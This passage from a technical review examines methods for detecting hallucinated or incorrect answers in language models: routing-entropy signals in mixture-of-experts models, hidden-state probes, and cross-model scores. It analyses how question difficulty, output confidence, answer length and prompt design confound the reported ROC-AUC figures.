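The training data came from 2,318 RealtimeQA questions about current events, dated January 2024 to December 2025. Each model answered every question twice, once from memory and once with supporting text in the prompt. Each answer had at most 65 tokens. A judging model, GLM-5.1, compared each answer with the supporting text, marked the answer as grounded or hallucinated, and listed the unsupported phrases. Every token in those phrases counted as hallucinated.

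InnerExpert combines the routing measures at every layer with two scores available in any transformer, one from hidden states and one from attention. This gives 1,360 numbers per token for OLMoE and 4,470 for Gemma. A classifier turns these numbers into one score per token, and the answer's score is its highest token score. The test data were 365 RealtimeQA questions from January to June 2026 and 200 questions each from SQuAD, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and FreshQA, which covers fast-changing facts. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over the five test sets, with hallucinated answers as the positive class.

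| Score | OLMoE, answers | Gemma, answers | OLMoE, tokens | Gemma, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 | 0.574 | 0.446 |
| Entropy of expert usage | 0.613 | 0.884 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Effective number of experts | 0.685 | 0.784 | 0.675 | 0.602 |
| Expert similarity | 0.397 | 0.717 | 0.442 | 0.437 |
| Hidden-state score | 0.817 | 0.722 | 0.605 | 0.551 |
| Attention score | 0.748 | 0.799 | 0.303 | 0.313 |
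| Perplexity | 0.172 | 0.608 | – | – |
| Semantic Energy (five sampled answers) | 0.866 | 0.475 | – | – |
| HaluNet (trained, no routing signals) | 0.851 | 0.901 | – | – |
| InnerExpert | 0.882 | 0.912 | 0.736 | 0.753 |

Router entropy alone was poor at separating correct from hallucinated answers. It was slightly better than chance on OLMoE, but on Gemma it was inverted, and the hallucinated answer had lower entropy in about two-thirds of pairs. Nobody could have predicted from theory which direction would work for each model. The entropy of expert usage worked much better than router entropy on Gemma, but not on OLMoE.

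The ROC-AUC of Semantic Energy, a relative of semantic entropy, fell from 0.866 on OLMoE to slightly below chance on Gemma. Semantic entropy also fell, from 0.770 to 0.584, possibly because Gemma repeats the same errors across samples, which sampling methods miss. In the published examples, it states that a darts final hasn't been played yet and that a festival hasn't given out its awards. Fonseca and colleagues don't test whether Gemma repeats these errors in every sample.

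Single signals may also look better in this table than they would in use, because the answer-level figures use whichever way of combining token scores worked best for each method. The attention score had a ROC-AUC of 0.634 on OLMoE and 0.718 on Gemma in the main comparison, but 0.748 and 0.799 in this table. The 0.884 for the entropy of expert usage may be too high for the same reason.

### Did the prompt contain the answer?

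The labels depend heavily on whether the prompt included supporting text. In the training data, Gemma hallucinated in 85.4% of its answers without the text and 13.3% of those with it. For OLMoE, the shares were 99.7% and 66.2%. Only six of OLMoE's 2,318 answers without the text were labeled grounded.

A detector could exploit this without learning anything about errors. For Gemma, 85.6% of the grounded answers and 13.5% of the hallucinated ones came from prompts with supporting text. If a score is 1 for prompts with the text and 0 for those without it, the formula for two-valued scores gives a ROC-AUC of (1 + 0.856 − 0.135)/2, or 0.86. The same calculation gives 0.80 for OLMoE. These figures are for the training questions, but the 2026 RealtimeQA test questions have the same design.

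InnerExpert isn't given the presence of the supporting text as an input, and it records signals only from the answer's tokens. But those tokens can attend to the supporting text, which affects their hidden states, attention and routing, so the classifier may well be able to detect whether the text was there. HaluNet trained on the same labels and could have learned the same shortcut, while perplexity and the sampling methods aren't trained and couldn't have learned it. The shortcut may explain part of the trained detectors' lead, but it would be of little practical use because whoever runs the system already knows whether the prompt contained a document.

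A fairer test would compare only answers from memory, or only answers with supporting text, but OLMoE has too few grounded answers from memory for the first option. The description of the test data also leaves some doubt about what the models were given. According to the main text, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and FreshQA had no versions with supporting text, but the dataset statistics list 200 such answers for each.

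Labels based on supporting text don't always match the truth either. One question asked who had won a Director of the Year award, and the text identified the winner only as the director of "Barbie". Gemma answered "Greta Gerwig", which is correct, but the judge marked it as hallucinated because the name wasn't in the text.

One person checked 200 of the judge's labels and agreed with 93 of the 100 "grounded" labels and 80 of the 100 "hallucinated" ones. If the judge made errors at these rates, unrelated to the detector's score, even a perfect detector would have a measured ROC-AUC of only 0.5 + (0.93 + 0.80 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.865. InnerExpert exceeds that on both models. This may be because the judge is more accurate on typical answers than on this sample, which deliberately included many answers where the judge disagreed with a word-overlap method. InnerExpert may also have learned some of the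 judge's mistakes, because the same judge labelled both the training and the test data.

### Reversed baselines and answer length

Perplexity's ROC-AUC of 0.172 on OLMoE is far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so perplexity does carry signal. The hallucinated answer had lower perplexity in about 83% of pairs of correct and hallucinated answers, so reversing the score would give 0.828. On Natural Questions, reversed perplexity would reach 0.949, higher than InnerExpert's 0.926. Reversing a score after seeing the test results is unfair, but hallucinated answers tended to have lower perplexity on all five test sets. A classifier with perplexity as its only feature would probably have learned this direction from the RealtimeQA training data, just as InnerExpert learned to use its own features.

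Answer length could be the cause. OLMoE's hallucinated answers in the published examples are mostly long, and several stop mid-sentence at the 65-token limit. The predictable words around a wrong name would lower these answers' perplexity, as in the earlier Casablanca example. This is an inference, because Fonseca and colleagues report average lengths only by dataset, not separately for grounded and hallucinated answers, and include no length-only baseline.

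Length might also explain why the entropy of expert usage did so well on Gemma. In the examples, several of Gemma's grounded answers are just "19%", "Queen Mary 2" or "Luke Humphries", while its hallucinated ones are usually whole sentences. Expert usage tends to spread out as an answer gets longer. InnerExpert's answer score has a similar bias, because the maximum over 60 tokens tends to be higher than the maximum over three. But length is unlikely to be the full explanation. If length separated OLMoE's answers well enough to produce the perplexity result, it should also have helped the entropy of expert usage there, which reached only 0.613.

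InnerExpert's best token-level averages were 0.762 on OLMoE (with logistic regression) and 0.753 on Gemma, which Fonseca and colleagues compare with 0.639 and 0.551 for the best single-signal baselines. The attention score had a token-level ROC-AUC of about 0.3 and was below 0.5 on every dataset for both models. Reversing it would give about 0.69 and reduce InnerExpert's lead to about 0.07 on each model, but Fonseca and colleagues treat the score as unreliable for tokens because of its low ROC-AUC. The attention score adds the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 for each new token, so it falls steadily through the answer and may largely measure how far into the answer a token is.

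### What routing adds to an ordinary detector

The comparison with HaluNet is the closest test of whether routing signals help, because HaluNet uses token probabilities and hidden states but no routing. InnerExpert's answer-level lead over HaluNet is 0.011 on Gemma and 0.031 on OLMoE, though HaluNet did better on SQuAD with both models. Fonseca and colleagues wrote their own version of HaluNet because its code wasn't public, so the original might perform differently.

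The paper reports results for each signal alone and for all of them together, but not for a classifier without the routing signals. InnerExpert's advantage over the single signals could therefore come from training on thousands of labelled answers rather than from routing. The results also depended on the type of classifier. On OLMoE, the five types tested scored from 0.610 to 0.882, and the table shows the one with the highest answer-level average.

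Small samples make the OLMoE figures even less certain. TruthfulQA and Natural Questions each had only 19 grounded answers out of 400, and FreshQA had 22. With 19 grounded and 381 hallucinated answers, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.03 or 0.06 under Hanley and McNeil's formula, depending on which class counts as positive. The average over five datasets is more precise, but a lead of 0.031 could be noise.

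InnerExpert took about 3.5 seconds per 100 tokens on OLMoE, compared with 1.1 seconds for ordinary generation, 1.3 for HaluNet and 6 to 7 for the sampling methods. Most of the extra time went into extracting the full set of signals. Computing router entropy alone should add almost no time, because the model already computes the router's probabilities.

The version with the highest ROC-AUC also performed poorly when a threshold chosen on one dataset was applied to others. On Gemma, with a threshold chosen on RealtimeQA, its F1 was 0.80 on the new RealtimeQA questions but between 0.41 and 0.64 on the other four datasets. Flagging every answer as hallucinated would have given a higher F1 on all four.

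### Unfamiliar questions and wrong answers

Several papers report a ROC-AUC for how well routing signals separate familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, which is called out-of-distribution detection. This is different from separating correct answers from incorrect ones, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar question and wrong about a familiar one.

For example, suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 familiar questions and 50 of 100 unfamiliar ones. A signal that gives every familiar question the same high score and every unfamiliar question the same low score has a ROC-AUC of 1 for identifying unfamiliar questions. Its ROC-AUC for separating correct from incorrect answers is only 0.665, and within either set it does no better than chance.

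CARE's main uncertainty result is a ROC-AUC of 0.668 for separating ordinary questions from a shifted set, using a score that combines router entropy with disagreement among the chosen experts. Disagreement alone also gave a ROC-AUC of 0.668, so adding router entropy in equal parts brought no gain. Router entropy alone gave 0.651, and the highest output probability gave 0.640. Saliencro and colleagues describe the shifted questions as "harder-and-flatter". If "flatter" refers to the router's probabilities, their choice of questions guaranteed part of the result.

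They also ran a small test on correctness, in which the system rejected the 20% of questions with the lowest confidence. On familiar questions, accuracy on the rest was 54.2% with CARE's score and 55.1% with the ordinary output probability. On shifted questions, it was 53.5% with CARE's score and 52.0% with the output probability. CARE's score may therefore be more useful when the questions shift than for catching errors on familiar ones.

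Bayesian routing goes further and changes the router itself. In Li and Wicker's version, a small added network predicts a range of plausible scores for each expert instead of a single score. With $l_0$ for the original scores, the new ones are

$$l = l_0 + \Delta(h) + L(h)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\Delta(h)$ is a learned correction, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and the matrix $L(h)$ sets how much each score varies and which scores vary together. The layer draws several sets of scores, averages the resulting probabilities and picks the top $k$ experts. How much the scores vary for a given input then serves as a new uncertainty signal.

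Li's thesis compared this signal with simpler ones by measuring how well each separated OpenBookQA questions, which cover elementary science, from medical exam questions. The Granite model had been fine-tuned on OpenBookQA. The table gives the ROC-AUC for each signal.

| Router | Entropy of the model's output | Entropy of expert selection | Variance of the router's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.762 | 0.679 | – |
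| Random dropout in the router | 0.793 | 0.684 | 0.786 |
| Learned variance, experts independent | 0.844 | 0.682 | 0.835 |
| Learned variance, experts correlated | 0.853 | 0.692 | 0.844 |

The entropy of expert selection hardly changed across Li's modifications to the router. The variance of the scores performed much better, but the entropy of the model's output was slightly better still in every row. Changing the router therefore helped on this task, but the signals inside it had no advantage over the output's entropy.

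Li and Wicker extended the approach to Qwen and DeepSeek models. They report up to 94% lower calibration error and a 12% higher ROC-AUC for unfamiliar inputs, with less than 1% extra computation. The 12% is probably a relative increase, since the thesis's rise from 0.762 to 0.853 is also 12%. These results don't measure how well routing separates right answers from wrong ones, and they provide little evidence about routing signals in unmodified models.

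### Poor routes at low-confidence tokens

A router that strongly favours certain experts may still favour the wrong ones. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested this on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token. They took the model's own solutions to hard mathematics problems, keeping only those verified as correct. At each token, they tried 32 other sets of eight experts in the last expert layer, sampled from the 32 experts the router had scored highest, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the token it had actually written.

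A token counted as "confident" if its average probability under the alternative sets was above 0.9, and "fragile" if it was 0.5 or less. About 79% of tokens were confident and 7% were fragile. The router's own choice was the best of the 33 expert sets on 51.9% of confident tokens but only 0.8% of fragile ones. Picking at random would give 3%. The best set raised the average probability of the written token from 40.2% to 60.6% on fragile tokens but made almost no difference on confident ones.

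The gap of 20.4 percentage points overstates how much better the router could do. Picking the best of 33 options after seeing which token was right will show some improvement even if the options differ only by chance. Yoon and colleagues also note that some of the written tokens may have been lucky draws. Still, the router's choice on fragile tokens did about as well as a typical alternative, so its scores contained little information about which of these experts would work best.

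The same pattern appeared in OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with gaps of 12 to 25 points on fragile tokens. Yoon and colleagues trace it to the training loss, which measures only the result of the experts that ran, so the router never learns how a different set would have done on the same token. Extra training terms that spread work evenly across experts don't provide this information either. Retraining only the last router on comparisons between expert sets slightly improved the chance of solving competition problems within a given number of attempts for Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b.

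This is a reason to doubt router entropy as a sign of errors. On fragile tokens, where a mistake seems most likely, the router can concentrate on a few experts and still choose poorly, so low entropy may be weak evidence that an answer is correct. But Yoon and colleagues didn't measure router entropy, and because all the solutions they studied were correct, they couldn't test whether poor routing leads to wrong answers. The model's output probability already shows which tokens are fragile, so router entropy is worth recording only if it separates correct from incorrect answers that have similar output confidence.

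## Whether an internal signal adds to question difficulty and output confidence

The same condition applies to hidden states and attention. Any internal signal can get a high ROC-AUC by tracking something measurable without access to the model's internals, mainly the question's difficulty and the probability the model assigned to its answer. A claim about internals therefore depends on how much the signal adds to those two measures.

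### Easy questions against hard ones

Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, and answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. A method scores every answer to the easy question 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1. Pairing each of the 10 correct answers with each of the 10 incorrect ones gives 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the correct answer is to the easy question and the incorrect answer is to the hard one, so the correct answer scores higher. In one pair, the correct answer is to the hard question and the incorrect answer is to the easy one, so the correct answer scores lower. The other 18 pairs are ties between answers to the same question, and each tie counts as half. The pooled ROC-AUC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, but the within-question ROC-AUC is 0.50.

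Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relation as

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\, A_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\, A_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same question. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.18 and the area between questions is 81/82, or 0.988, which gives 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. (The formula weights every pair equally. Averaging over questions can give a slightly different within-question figure when some questions have more pairs than others.)

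In real datasets $\lambda$ is tiny. With 500 easy and 500 hard questions like these, only 9,000 of the 25 million pairs compare answers to the same question. Ordering all of those correctly, and changing nothing else, would raise the pooled area by less than 0.0002. With one answer per question, the most common design, the pooled area includes no within-question comparisons, so $\lambda$ is zero.

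The use of the signal determines whether the pooled or within-question area matters. A system that flags doubtful answers, declines to answer or passes questions to a stronger model can rely on the pooled area, because a hard question is a good reason to do any of these. A system that samples several answers and returns the best one needs a high within-question area, because a score based only on the question would be the same for every candidate. A claim that a signal shows whether a particular attempt went wrong also requires a high within-question area.

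### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut measured how well question difficulty alone separates correct from incorrect answers, using 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Each solution's score was the share of the model's other solutions to the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems there was only one other solution, so the score was 1 if that solution was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The score uses neither the text of the problem nor the solution being scored, yet its ROC-AUC was 0.873. On 64 questions from GPQA-diamond, a multiple-choice set, with 256 answers each by Llama 3.3 70B, the ROC-AUC was 0.917.

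This score can't be used as a detector because computing it requires answers to the same question that have already been graded. It shows the ROC-AUC a probe could reach just by recognising hard problems. According to Bulut, published ROC-AUCs for probes on reasoning models have ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, so difficulty could account for many of these results.

To test whether an internal signal adds to question difficulty, Bulut rebuilt a probe from an earlier study. He used 128 competition problems, each with 256 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A probe on the hidden states of the first four tokens had a ROC-AUC of 0.849 when solutions to all the problems were pooled, close to the 0.84 in the original study. Bulut then used the same probe to compare solutions to the same problem, for the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions. The within-problem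 ROC-AUC was 0.496 or 0.515, depending on how he weighted the problems, and both intervals included 0.5. It stayed at chance at all ten positions he tested, up to 512 tokens.

That probe was trained on pooled data, so it may have learned difficulty because that was easiest to learn. Bulut then trained another probe after subtracting each problem's average hidden state, which removes whatever all the attempts at a problem share. Its AUC was still at chance after four tokens and reached 0.556 after 32. Probes fitted separately to each problem showed a strong signal for three of the 22 problems. In two of those three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning, which a reader could also notice from the text.

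When a dataset has only one answer per question, the remaining option is to compare the signal with a baseline built from the question. Bulut did this for two small models, using the problem's difficulty level, topic and a few counts from its text as the baseline. The baseline had a ROC-AUC of 0.83, and adding 15 measures of the model's early computation raised it to 0.85. The test used 17 problems, and the interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so the result is consistent with both a useful gain and no gain.

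Other probes lose less AUC when the comparison is limited to answers to the same question. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compares pooled and within-question AUC for three detectors, HARP, ACT-ViT and LOTUS. On TyDiQA-GP, the pooled and within-question values were close for all three. On TruthfulQA, HARP's AUC dropped noticeably more within questions than the others' did. The share of pooled AUC that comes from question difficulty therefore has to be measured for each detector and dataset.

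A detector can also score well by using cues in the text itself. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares detectors on Llama 3.3 70B with a baseline that uses only text embeddings. One detector, DRIFT, had ROC-AUCs above 0.85 on the HaluEval and MedHallu datasets, but the text baseline scored higher on both.

### Holding output confidence fixed

Let $T$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, $c$ the model's output confidence and $R$ the internal signal. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers*, ask whether

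$$P(T=1 \mid c, R) \neq P(T=1 \mid c)$$

for values of $c$ and $R$ that actually occur. In words, among answers with the same confidence, does the signal still separate right from wrong?

A signal can have a ROC-AUC above 0.5 and still add nothing to output confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with high confidence, 90 of them correct, and 100 with low confidence, 50 of them correct. A routing measure classifies 80% of the high-confidence answers and 20% of the low-confidence ones as "focused", and within each group the rate is the same for correct and incorrect answers. Then 82 of the 140 correct answers are focused, but only 18 of the 60 incorrect ones, so the measure has a ROC-AUC of 0.643. Confidence alone has a ROC-AUC of 0.738, and adding the routing measure doesn't change it.

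A signal can pass this test and fail the within-question comparison, or the reverse, because the two control for different things. Answers to the same question can differ in confidence, and answers with the same confidence can come from questions of very different difficulty.

Researchers fit one classifier to everything available outside the model and another that also gets the hidden states, then compare their ROC-AUCs. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this with an unusually full baseline. Its five sources were the answer itself, its length and format, the text, the token probabilities together with agreement between samples, and the wording of the prompt. They trained a classifier on each source, then a final one on the five scores. To add hidden states, they gave the final classifier a sixth score.

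The experiments used two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B had to supply catalogue identifiers for attack techniques and software weaknesses, and a response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The second task was multiple choice.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | +0.0016 |
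| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | +0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | +0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | +0.060 |

All four intervals for the gain exclude zero. The hidden states had their highest areas on the identifier task but added least there, because the baseline area was already close to 1. For Qwen, the identifier string alone gave an area of 0.983. The same identifiers could appear in the training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones were fake.

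The last gain in the table partly reflects a weak baseline. Llama's responses often included an explanation, but the baseline used only the text of the selected option. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the baseline rose to 0.769 and the gain fell to 0.039. Leaving out the token probabilities and sample agreement increased the gain but made the final detector worse. A large gain can therefore mean that the baseline is missing easily obtained information.

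Raw gains in area understate the improvement when the baseline is already close to 1. Qwen's baseline of 0.989 left 0.011 to gain, and its gain of 0.0016 was 14% of that. When the baseline included the full response, adding hidden states closed between 14% and 17% of the remaining gap in all four cases, so their contribution was more even than the raw gains suggest.

It is unclear whether that contribution reflects anything more than question difficulty. The multiple-choice task had only one answer from the model per question, so correct and incorrect answers to the same question could not be compared. The baseline represented each question by counts of its words and letter sequences, which are a crude guide to difficulty, and hidden states may simply represent difficulty better.

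Hidden states can also add little because a probe trained on correctness may instead learn the model's own judgement of its answer, which usually agrees with correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines cases where the two conflict, in four models of up to 14 billion parameters. When the model's judgement was confident but mistaken, ordinary correctness probes often ranked wrong answers it had judged correct above right answers it had judged wrong. Such a probe would do well on a typical test set but miss the same errors as P(True).

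### A looped model under both controls

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested one signal while controlling for both question difficulty and output confidence. Kirin used Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times, so a probe can read every layer on every pass. In synthetic logic problems, the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. The probe read the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and Kirin excluded responses that had stated an answer by then.

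On a first set of questions, the hidden states had an area of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the log-probabilities of the same tokens. The gap looks like strong evidence for the internals, but neither score had to compete with difficulty. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and added six facts about each to the baseline, including the number of reasoning steps it needs and which option is correct. (Nobody would know the correct option for a new question. Kirin included it because the hidden states carried information about it.)

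| Score on the second set | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0.530 |
| Log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of them together | 0.734 |

The hidden states alone did no better than the baseline with question features. Adding them to that baseline raised the ROC-AUC by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The interval is wide because only 59 of the 735 test answers were wrong. The result also depended on how the software divided the training questions, with the interval excluding zero in 16 of 31 arbitrary divisions.

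An earlier version of the combined classifier compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of baseline features, which left the baseline features with almost no weight. The classifier was in effect a hidden-state probe, so the comparison tested whether hidden states beat the baseline rather than whether they added to it. This flaw could easily go unnoticed elsewhere. Kirin fixed it by compressing only the hidden states.

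The within-question result was clearer. The probe scored the correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question in 74% of 73 test pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Question difficulty can't explain the probe's result, because both answers in a pair are to the same question.

However, timing can explain much of it. Kirin scored the answers in all 237 such pairs, using a probe that had not trained on the question. In 78% of the pairs, the model stated its incorrect answer earlier in the text than its correct one. The probe was right on 76% of those pairs and on 52% of the rest, which is about chance. Nearly all the final answers came after the 48 tokens that the probe read, so the probe seems to pick up early signs that the model will reach an answer quickly. This is information about the attempt, but it is much narrower than information about whether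 the logic is sound.

The signs are also visible in the text. A classifier that counted words and letter sequences in the same 48 tokens ordered 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, and DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the purpose, ordered 72% correctly. The probe ordered only 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on a related version of the Ouro model. Both intervals include 50%, so the effect may not extend beyond one model and one task.

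Kirin also tested whether its probes help in practice, which these figures are meant to predict. On 32 questions that each had four finished answers, some right and some wrong, a probe on the complete answers picked a correct one 27 times. Random choice would average 20.7, and a selector based on surface features such as length picked a correct one 24 times, which is too close to the probe's result to show that either is better. In deciding when to decline to answer, the early probe added no measurable benefit once the system had sampled four answers and compared them for agreement. Its remaining advantage is that it is available after 48 tokens, before any of those answers exist.

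### Code from diffusion models

Diffusion language models start from a sequence of blanks and fill it in over many steps, so a program can still change while a probe reads it. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) probed six such models that write code. They used unit tests to judge whether each program was correct. To compare the probes with output confidence, they kept only problems with at least one passing and one failing program, computed the ROC-AUC within each problem and averaged the results.

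For DiffuCoder-7B, the probe's within-problem ROC-AUC was 0.842, compared with 0.838 for token entropy (with the sign reversed) and 0.798 for a second confidence score. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, the probe's was 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the log-probability of the program. Neither result is a reason to prefer the hidden states to output confidence.

The comparison also favours the probe. Miglani and colleagues reported the probe's area at its best layer, which they chose using the same programs they measured it on, whereas entropy involved no such choice. This could inflate the probe's area considerably, because the DiffuCoder comparison has just 19 problems with five programs each. At that size, the area of a useless score has a standard error of 0.07 to 0.08, and the probe leads entropy by 0.004. The study's bootstrap can't resolve this uncertainty either,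 because it merged problems that a resample had drawn more than once. Miglani and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from its intervals.

Another test used programs that differed by one small edit, such as "<" changed to "<=". DiffuCoder's probe separated passing from failing versions with ROC-AUCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two benchmarks. A difference in overall coding style can't explain that, so the signal seems connected to correctness. But it isn't clear that the signal adds any information beyond the model's output confidence.

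Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction didn't improve the model's code. DiffuCoder solved 15 of 30 tasks without a push, 14 with a push towards "passing" and 5 with a push the other way. With random pushes of the same size, it solved 14 or 15. The direction therefore has some effect on behaviour, but the harmful push also cut the number of programs that compiled from 26 to 16, which suggests general damage as much as a change specific to correctness.

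### An audit of routing entropy in image classifiers

Liang and colleagues test whether routing in attention-residual models helps separate correct from incorrect answers after accounting for question difficulty and output confidence. In most transformers, each layer adds its output to a running total. In an attention-residual model, each layer instead takes a weighted mix of earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the input. Routing entropy here is the entropy of those weights.

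The models were image classifiers trained from scratch on the small images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They were not language models and had no experts, so the results are not direct evidence about signals like InnerExpert's, but the same method can be applied to those signals.

Liang and colleagues fitted classifiers across 24 trained models to predict whether each image label was right. They measured log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability a classifier gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.693. A classifier given the confidence and every layer's routing entropy had a log-loss 0.0003 lower than one given the same confidence and another image's entropies, but 0.0013 higher than one given confidence alone. The intervals for both differences exclude zero.

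The first comparison uses a shuffled signal, which is a common control, but it doesn't test whether routing adds information beyond confidence. Shuffling the entropies between images also breaks their link with confidence, so the real entropies can perform better just by repeating information already in the confidence scores. Someone who had run only this comparison would have concluded that routing carries extra information.

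The loss from adding routing doesn't prove that routing is uninformative either. Let $I$ be the information that routing adds once confidence is known. Let $\Delta e$ be how much further the classifier with routing falls short of its best possible version than the classifier without it does. The improvement in log-loss from adding routing is

$$G = I - \Delta e.$$

$I$ can't be negative, but a classifier with more inputs is harder to fit, so $\Delta e$ can outweigh it.

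Liang and colleagues measured this by simulating correctness labels in which routing had an effect of known size. With an effect of 0.010 nats (the unit of log-loss), their classifier recovered 24% to 59% of the possible gain. With an effect of 0.005 nats, it recovered at most 32%, and in one of the four settings it did worse than confidence alone. An effect of 0.005 nats could therefore exist in the real data and go undetected.

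Thirty separate tests also compared images with high and low routing entropy at similar confidence. None was significant after correction for the number of tests. The strongest result, with a p-value of 0.038, did not replicate in two retrained copies of the same model, where the p-values were 0.48 and 0.70.

### Whether a second model does as well

If a signal reflects information a model has about its own answers, it should be hard to match using another model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) scores one model's answer by its perplexity under a second model. This requires no training and no text generation by the second model.

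On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, this score had an average ROC-AUC of 0.727 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.595 for the answering model's own token entropy. Its ROC-AUC was higher in 12 of the 15 pairs. When Qwen2.5-7B read OLMo-7B's answers, the score had an ROC-AUC of 0.896, compared with 0.503 for OLMo-7B's own entropy. A hidden-state probe could therefore beat the model's own entropy by a wide margin on MMLU without using any information unavailable to another model reading the answer.

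The second model had its own advantage because it was at least as accurate as the first in every pair. On a multiple-choice question, assigning low probability to an answer is almost the same as choosing a different one, so the score partly measures whether the second model can answer the question correctly.

A second model's perplexity does poorly at separating correct from incorrect answers when the two models make the same errors. On TriviaQA without supporting text, the answering model's own entropy did slightly better on average, with a ROC-AUC of 0.779 against 0.750. In one TriviaQA pair, Mistral-7B answered and Qwen2.5-7B read the answers, and the two models had nearly the same accuracy. Qwen's perplexity had a ROC-AUC of 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy had 0.847.

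*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tests self-knowledge with trained predictors. After fine-tuning on MMLU questions and responses, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct. Llama may still have private knowledge about its own answers, but the result shows that a stronger judge can predict their correctness better without it.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) makes a closer comparison, between a probe on the answering model's hidden states and the best probe on another model's. If the two perform equally well, the answering model's hidden states may represent only the question and the text. Srey and colleagues, for example, found that probes on a second model matched those on the model that had written the claims. The comparison is most informative on questions that only one of the models answers correctly, because when both succeed and fail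 on the same questions, a probe on either one can learn the same pattern of difficulty.

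## Internal signals compared with the confidence a model states

Many studies compare an internal signal with the number the same model gives when asked how confident it is. They usually find that the internal signal has the higher ROC-AUC, which means it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more often.

When an internal signal has a higher ROC-AUC than the model's stated confidence, papers often present this as evidence for the stronger claim that the model knows which of its answers are wrong but doesn't say so. For that claim to hold, the signal must contain information about the answer itself, not only about how hard the question is. The model must also have access to that information when it states its confidence, which a successful probe doesn't establish.

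*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's hidden states must encode whether it will refuse a question, because the model itself determines that, but need not encode whether its answer is correct, which depends on facts outside the model. In the study's tests, hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than the best baseline built from the prompt and the question's difficulty category, and 2.5 points worse on one group of questions.

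### Token probabilities against stated confidence

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, two models of about 2 billion parameters that take images and text as input. Each model picked the name of the dish in a photograph from four options. The test used 100 photographs, first clean and then with six kinds of damage, such as blur and darkening, at three levels of severity.

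The "internal" confidence in this study is the average probability of the tokens in the answer. It doesn't use hidden states, so the study compares two scores taken from the output. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, and the ROC-AUC of its stated confidence was usually near 0.5. Token probability had a ROC-AUC of 0.82 to 0.99 in every condition except severe darkening. The table shows some of the Qwen2-VL results.

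| Photographs | Wrong answers out of about 100 | ROC-AUC, stated | ROC-AUC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong rotation | 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe darkening | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

With a single wrong answer, the ROC-AUC is the share of correct answers that score above it. A score unrelated to correctness would reach an ROC-AUC of 0.92 or more about 9% of the time. Ferdous treats the difference on clean photographs as statistically robust because the two bootstrap intervals don't overlap. But resampling one wrong answer can't show how a different wrong answer would have scored.

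The conditions with 7 to 13 errors are better evidence, and in them token probability has a ROC-AUC 0.22 to 0.45 higher than stated confidence. But these conditions reuse the same photographs, so they aren't independent tests. With 78 errors, stated confidence did slightly better, though the intervals overlap widely. SmolVLM gave a usable confidence in only one of five trial runs, so its results can't show which signal is better.

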